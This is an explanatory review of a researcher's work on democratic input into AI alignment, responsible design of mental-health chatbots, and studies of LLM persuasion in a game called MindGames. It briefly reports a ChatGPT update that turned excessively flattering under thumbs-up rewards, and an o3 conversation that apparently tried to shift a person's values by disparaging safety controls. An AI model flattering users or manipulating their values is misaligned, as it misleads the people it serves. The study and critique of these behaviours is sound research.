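Alignment means making AI systems behave in line with human values, which raises the question of whose values and who decides. Cooper's first answer, in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology* (2023), was deliberative democracy, in which the people subject to a decision make it together and must give each other reasons as well as state preferences. He pointed out that a company's staff can never be as diverse as the societies that use its product, and argued that a small group of developers cannot foresee all the risks and has no democratic legitimacy to settle them.

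He proposed that HCI researchers help set the rules for who may join such deliberations, build platforms where members can talk to developers and each other, and find ways to use the resulting decisions in technical work. He also wondered whether RLHF could use feedback from groups. He was fairly hopeful in the paper, which came out in March 2023, two months before the survey.

A year later he was less so. By then, OpenAI had funded experiments in "democratic inputs", and Anthropic had used public deliberation to draft a constitution, a set of written principles, for its model Claude. Cooper and Zafiroglu agreed that these exercises improved on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since they included non-users and let people reason together. But most of them relied on the assumption that agreement was possible and desirable, and the companies running them had a commercial interest in reaching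 it. The companies also asked people only about a model's outputs. A teacher, for example, could help write the rule for how ChatGPT answers essay requests but have no say in whether OpenAI should release ChatGPT to students before there is a working detector for AI-written text.

Cooper's view of alignment centres on giving groups ways to contest the purpose and use of LLMs, because collecting individual preferences about outputs leaves both to the companies. Since 2023 he had wanted people to discuss where LLMs should be used, but he became less confident that companies would let deliberation reach that question, and he came to see refusal and lasting disagreement as legitimate results. The interviewee who dismissed consensus-building was worried about innovation. Cooper also distrusts consensus, but because he is worried about the people who get outvoted.

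### The case for collecting preferences

There is a good case for the user feedback Cooper criticises. Frik and colleagues point out that it is cheap, covers real situations at a scale audits can't match, and may be more representative than trained annotators' views. It helped reduce false answers in GPT-4, which is what someone in Hood's position needs. But in 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, partly because of a reward signal that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had approved of individual answers, but their combined approval helped make the product worse. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier findings that thumbs ratings and short replies are noisy, sparse and skewed towards simple acceptance or rejection.

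Better sampling would fix some of this. Frik and colleagues describe a survey by Kirk and colleagues (2024) in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 LLMs. Preferences differed between groups, and average scores hid what minorities preferred. A company could use such data to see disagreement that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't show, though the company would still decide what to do about it.

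OpenAI's largest step in this direction is its work on the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. As a result, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible.

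The 80 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI also acknowledges that its ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Participants never reviewed the Spec, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them. They also worked alone, so the exercise was less deliberative than the ones Cooper had criticised the year before. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee may propose a change and that a group from across the company approves the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, but the public does not vote on the Spec.

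OpenAI's own account therefore largely supports Cooper's reply that deliberating on rules for outputs does not shift power. But he understates what such rules can do. Default behaviour on political topics reaches everyone who uses the product, so changing it matters even if the company makes the final decision.

Group participation and preference data can also work together. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, spent two years with 30 community organisations in Montréal, who helped define what makes a public space inclusive. Residents then compared images using six criteria from that work, and their comparisons were used to tune an image generator. In a later workshop, 700 judgements favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a sign that people need further discussion, and doesn't try to eliminate them through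 training. Cooper would probably approve, but the study covered only one city and one kind of image, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the 30 organisations.

### Two proposals

Cooper ends by calling for new funding models, evaluation measures and publication formats for projects with a particular community, so that relationships and local knowledge are valued as highly as technical contributions. He also wants brokers to champion the community's interests in these projects. For large systems, he wants people with a shared concern about LLMs to organise and challenge the models' outputs, the politics of their development and the settings where companies deploy them.

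His evidence supports the first proposal fairly well. The brokers, who worked in several countries and kinds of organisation, described the same pressure to publish general, technical results that was blamed in the 2022 review. Neither study tested a reform, so it remains a reasonable guess that different incentives would give participants more power, and they might only give researchers more time.

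There is strong evidence of the problem that the second proposal addresses, but little evidence that the proposal would work. The survey shows that ChatGPT's feedback features gave groups no way to take part as groups, and the disruptive events show problems that individual ratings could not have solved. But none of the four studies follows a group that organised against an LLM and changed what a company did. Some of the brokers in civil society had campaigned about systems already in use, but those were not LLMs. The closest example is Hood, who acted alone and had lawyers. OpenAI blocked prompts about him, but questions about the bribery scandal could still bring up false claims that he was involved. The thesis also doesn't settle who may speak for an affected group, which Cooper had listed in 2023 as the first thing to work out.

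## What is his present role, and what is he working on?

The ANU School of Cybernetics reported in January 2026 that Cooper was a postdoctoral researcher in Cornell's DesignAI group, studying how people interact with AI and how it should be governed, mainly in connection with mental health. Qian Yang, an assistant professor of information science, directs the group and studies how to turn new AI technology into software that is useful in messy real-world settings. Two papers from February and April 2026 also list Cooper at Cornell.

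He is also a research affiliate of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which the philosopher Seth Lazar set up at ANU to study moral and political questions about AI. The lab's out-of-date profile page still lists him as a PhD candidate.

### Chatbots without a clinician

At CHI in April 2026, Cooper and five co-authors, including Yang, published *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*. They ask what responsible design means for LLM tools that people use for their mental well-being without a clinician's prescription or supervision. Some of these tools are made for well-being, while others, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose.

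In a survey of 1,500 young adults in the United States, 34 per cent had turned to AI chatbots for mental health support, according to Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026). The survey linked this use to more symptoms of anxiety and depression. That doesn't show that chatbots cause the symptoms, since distressed people may be more likely to try one, but it suggests that many users are not the generally healthy people makers intend these tools for.

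US law regulates the tools lightly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating mental illness as a medical device, while the Federal Trade Commission oversees well-being tools as consumer technology. Companies that tried to meet the medical standard anyway have mostly fared badly. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that once operated in over 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the agency hadn't worked out how to regulate it and partly because LLM-based rivals didn't seek approval. The usual alternative is to detect suicidal messages and show a crisis hotline, which seems inadequate when over a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Cooper and his colleagues wanted a standard that designers could meet.

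They started by interviewing 18 experts for about an hour each. Eleven worked in health technology and design, and seven in ethics, law or policy. Their views had little in common at first, and the health policy experts were confused about why anyone wanted to interview them about chatbots. But it made sense to everyone to compare some tools to nutritional supplements and others to over-the-counter drugs.

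The team then analysed more than 100 US statutes, regulations, guidance documents and court cases to see what the law requires of each. Because a chatbot responds to its user and a pill doesn't, they also looked at services, starting with primary care. They then added yoga instruction as an example of a service that promises no particular health outcome. They took their draft back to experts in nine long interviews and two shorter conversations. Six of these experts were new, all clinicians or medical researchers, which brought the total to 24. The first group of experts had suggested the supplement and drug analogies themselves. Later experts agreed to the primary care and yoga analogies only after the researchers had proposed them, so the support for those two is weaker.

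### One chatbot, four sets of duties

The four analogies form a grid. One axis is what the maker guarantees, and to whom. The other is whether the maker is more like a distributor, who passes on something that works and must not spoil it, or a service provider, whose delivery can make it work better or worse.

| | Maker as distributor | Maker as service provider |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees relief to people with specific conditions | Over-the-counter drug | Primary care provider |
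| Promises general improvement to healthy people, with little or no guarantee | Nutritional supplement | Yoga instructor |

An "active ingredient" is the proven mechanism by which a tool improves well-being. The paper's usual example is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. ChatGPT has no stated active ingredient when someone uses it to unwind, and none of the experts described such a tool as responsible. Several compared it to social media, where companies found out too late that anger and polarisation kept people engaged.

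A company that sells a cognitive behavioral therapy chatbot like a supplement guarantees no result. The experts were more worried that someone who needs a psychiatrist would use the chatbot instead, or that users would let it replace their friends, than that it might not work. One clinician warned that a therapy bot could worsen obsessive thinking in someone with undiagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder. The company therefore has to label the chatbot honestly, watch for overuse and direct unsuitable users elsewhere, even though it may lose money by doing so.

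If the chatbot is more like a yoga instructor, how it guides a user through the exercises can strengthen or weaken the CBT. The company still guarantees nothing, and its main risks and duties stay the same.

To offer the chatbot as an over-the-counter drug, the company would need clinical trials showing that it relieves a specific problem. The main concerns would then be safety and effectiveness. Equal access would also matter, because several experts would not call a tool safe and effective unless it was so for all demographic groups. Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, may be a real example. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), it was the first mental health chatbot built on generative AI with published clinical trial results.

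Under the primary care provider analogy, the company guarantees that each user either benefits from the CBT or gets an effective referral to clinical care. Because referral is part of the service, the chatbot is less likely to keep people away from a clinician. The company is responsible for care and referral, whereas under the other three analogies, most experts held adult users responsible for their own choices once they had honest and complete information.

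The top half of the grid is more useful than the bottom half, where supplements and yoga instructors have the same risks and the same division of responsibility, so a designer gains little by knowing which one applies. Cooper and colleagues are also inconsistent about an untested CBT chatbot, which they put with the supplements in their diagram but compare to a yoga instructor in their findings.

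Suicide risk raises a further difficulty. Many of the clinicians wanted these tools to carry out a proper risk assessment and guarantee a referral, so the paper lists the handling of suicidal users first among its tests for every kind of tool. That's sensible, but it goes well beyond what anyone expects of a yoga instructor, and it pushes all well-being chatbots some way towards primary care. A single user of a general-purpose chatbot can also move from small talk to thoughts of self-harm, and the paper leaves open how one tool should shift between the four roles.

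### How much rare harm is acceptable?

The experts agreed that a tool's risks should be in proportion to its guaranteed benefits, but disagreed about what to do with a tool that helps many people and gravely harms a few. Most of those from medicine, health policy and health technology would accept such a tool if users knew the risk. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious, sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one in 1,000 patients. A clinical psychologist argued that mental health research is held to a stricter standard than cancer research, where people accept that some patients will get worse.

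The experts with strong reservations came mainly from ethics and human-centred design. One brought up a teenager's suicide, which a lawsuit blames on the chatbot service Character.AI, and asked whether a tool that is fine for most people is "the best we can do".

The comparison with lamotrigine is weaker than it looks. Doctors know roughly how often the drug causes the reaction, and the nurse discusses it with patients. Cooper and colleagues describe the risks of chatbots as still unfolding and hard to measure, and the tools they studied have no prescriber. Scale matters too. At a rate of one in 1,000, a tool with ten million users would seriously harm 10,000 people. Some risk may still be acceptable, because untreated mental illness also kills people. But a company that makes that argument needs good evidence that its tool works, and few of these tools have been through trials.

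The experts also disagreed about whether a supplement-like tool can be responsible. Some accepted a tool that does little good as long as it does no harm, while others thought limited usefulness disqualified it. A digital health professor considered using warnings to deter people, like those on tobacco, but doubted they would work, since people eat Oreos despite the nutrition label. Two experts began to question whether proportionate risk was a high enough standard, though neither could propose a better one.

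### Why the study has no users

Cooper and his co-authors studied how designers might deal with benefits and risks that nobody can yet fully observe or measure. They chose not to interview patients or users because they thought interviews about people's experiences of existing tools were unsuitable for this. Other researchers had already done such interviews, and the paper summarises their findings.

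This is a fair reason for some of the risks. A user can't tell how often chatbots delay treatment across a population, and may not realise that one has delayed their own. But how much rare harm to accept is a question about values, which better measurement won't settle. In his doctoral work, Cooper argued that affected people should be able to contest what LLMs are for, because developers have no special authority to decide this. Here the experts often split along professional lines on this kind of question, and the people who would bear the risk had no say.

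The team's explanation also treats talking to users as a way of collecting experiences, a much narrower idea of participation than the one in Cooper's thesis. The team could have taken the four analogies to patients and bereaved families when it went back to the experts. The analogies are easy to understand, and the team offers them as a starting point for wider debate. Cooper was one of six authors, so the choice wasn't his alone, but he was the first author and had spent years criticising projects that left affected people out.

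### Can a chatbot work out what someone wants?

Cooper has also worked with Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford University, on whether LLMs have a "theory of mind", the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what people believe and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she is away. The person taking the test has to predict where she will look for it. LLMs can often answer such questions, but they may be relying on a simple pattern, such as "people look for things where they last saw them".

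In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs could use an understanding of someone's mental states to change what that person does. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development or public trust, so there are nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and cannot lie, while the target doesn't know four of them.

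Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target dislikes fast development and currently prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases public trust, which the target likes, the target will choose B. To win, the persuader must therefore reveal two of the missing facts and withhold the other two.

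The target was a scripted bot that always made the best choice given its values and the information it had. It answered questions honestly but gave no information unless asked. The persuader could see the target's information and values in the "revealed" version of the game, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version.

A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely succeeds. For n facts, with repeats allowed, the chance of avoiding both harmful facts is (7/9)^n, and the chance of then revealing both useful ones is 1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n. The chance of doing both peaks at about 7.5 per cent, when n = 6. Moore and colleagues used a higher figure, 10 per cent, as their benchmark for chance.

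The 124 human participants won 29 per cent of the hidden games, about 11 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1-preview, which did not do significantly better than chance. When the target's mind was revealed, o1-preview won 78 per cent and the humans 22 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 won around 70 per cent of the revealed games, while GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models won 20 per cent or less. All four of the other models did about as badly as o1-preview in the hidden games.

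The models' main failing was asking too little. Humans asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40 per cent of games, and the models in at most 23 per cent. In its first message, o1-preview typically disclosed more than two facts, while humans averaged half a fact. But when the researchers made it choose explicitly between asking and disclosing at each turn, it won 80 per cent of the hidden games. That figure comes from only 20 games, but it suggests that o1-preview could use the answers well enough but rarely asked for them on its own. Humans also found the game hard, and some never won.

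### Persuasion without understanding

The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's o3, a newer reasoning model from April 2025. Against the bot, o3 had the same weakness, winning 6 per cent of hidden games and 65 per cent of revealed ones. The researchers then replaced the bot with people, who played a role with assigned values in one experiment and acted on their own values in another.

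| Target | Version | o3 won | Humans won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Scripted bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3 was at least as persuasive as the human players, though its lead in the hidden games was not statistically significant. It asked fewer than one question per hidden game on average. People often volunteer what they think, which the bot never did, and arguments that don't address what they know or want can still persuade them. In one conversation, o3 appeared to try to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

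The 94 per cent figure is shaky because it comes from just 18 games. The researchers dropped more than half of the games in both experiments with people, mostly because the target's first choice did not match their values. Being persuaded wasn't necessarily bad for the targets. With assigned values, they almost never chose worse than the bot would have with the same information, and sometimes chose better.

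Even so, the result is relevant to Cooper's work on mental health. A well-being chatbot could change what a user thinks without finding out what they need, and the user might still be pleased with the conversation. One clinician in the CHI study complained that makers judge these tools mainly by how satisfied users say they are.

Newer models do better on a related task that involves no conversation. The player has to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects or sending people into rooms. GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though it was less consistent than they were across settings. The player is told which beliefs to produce, so the task doesn't show whether GPT-5 would ask a stranger the right questions.
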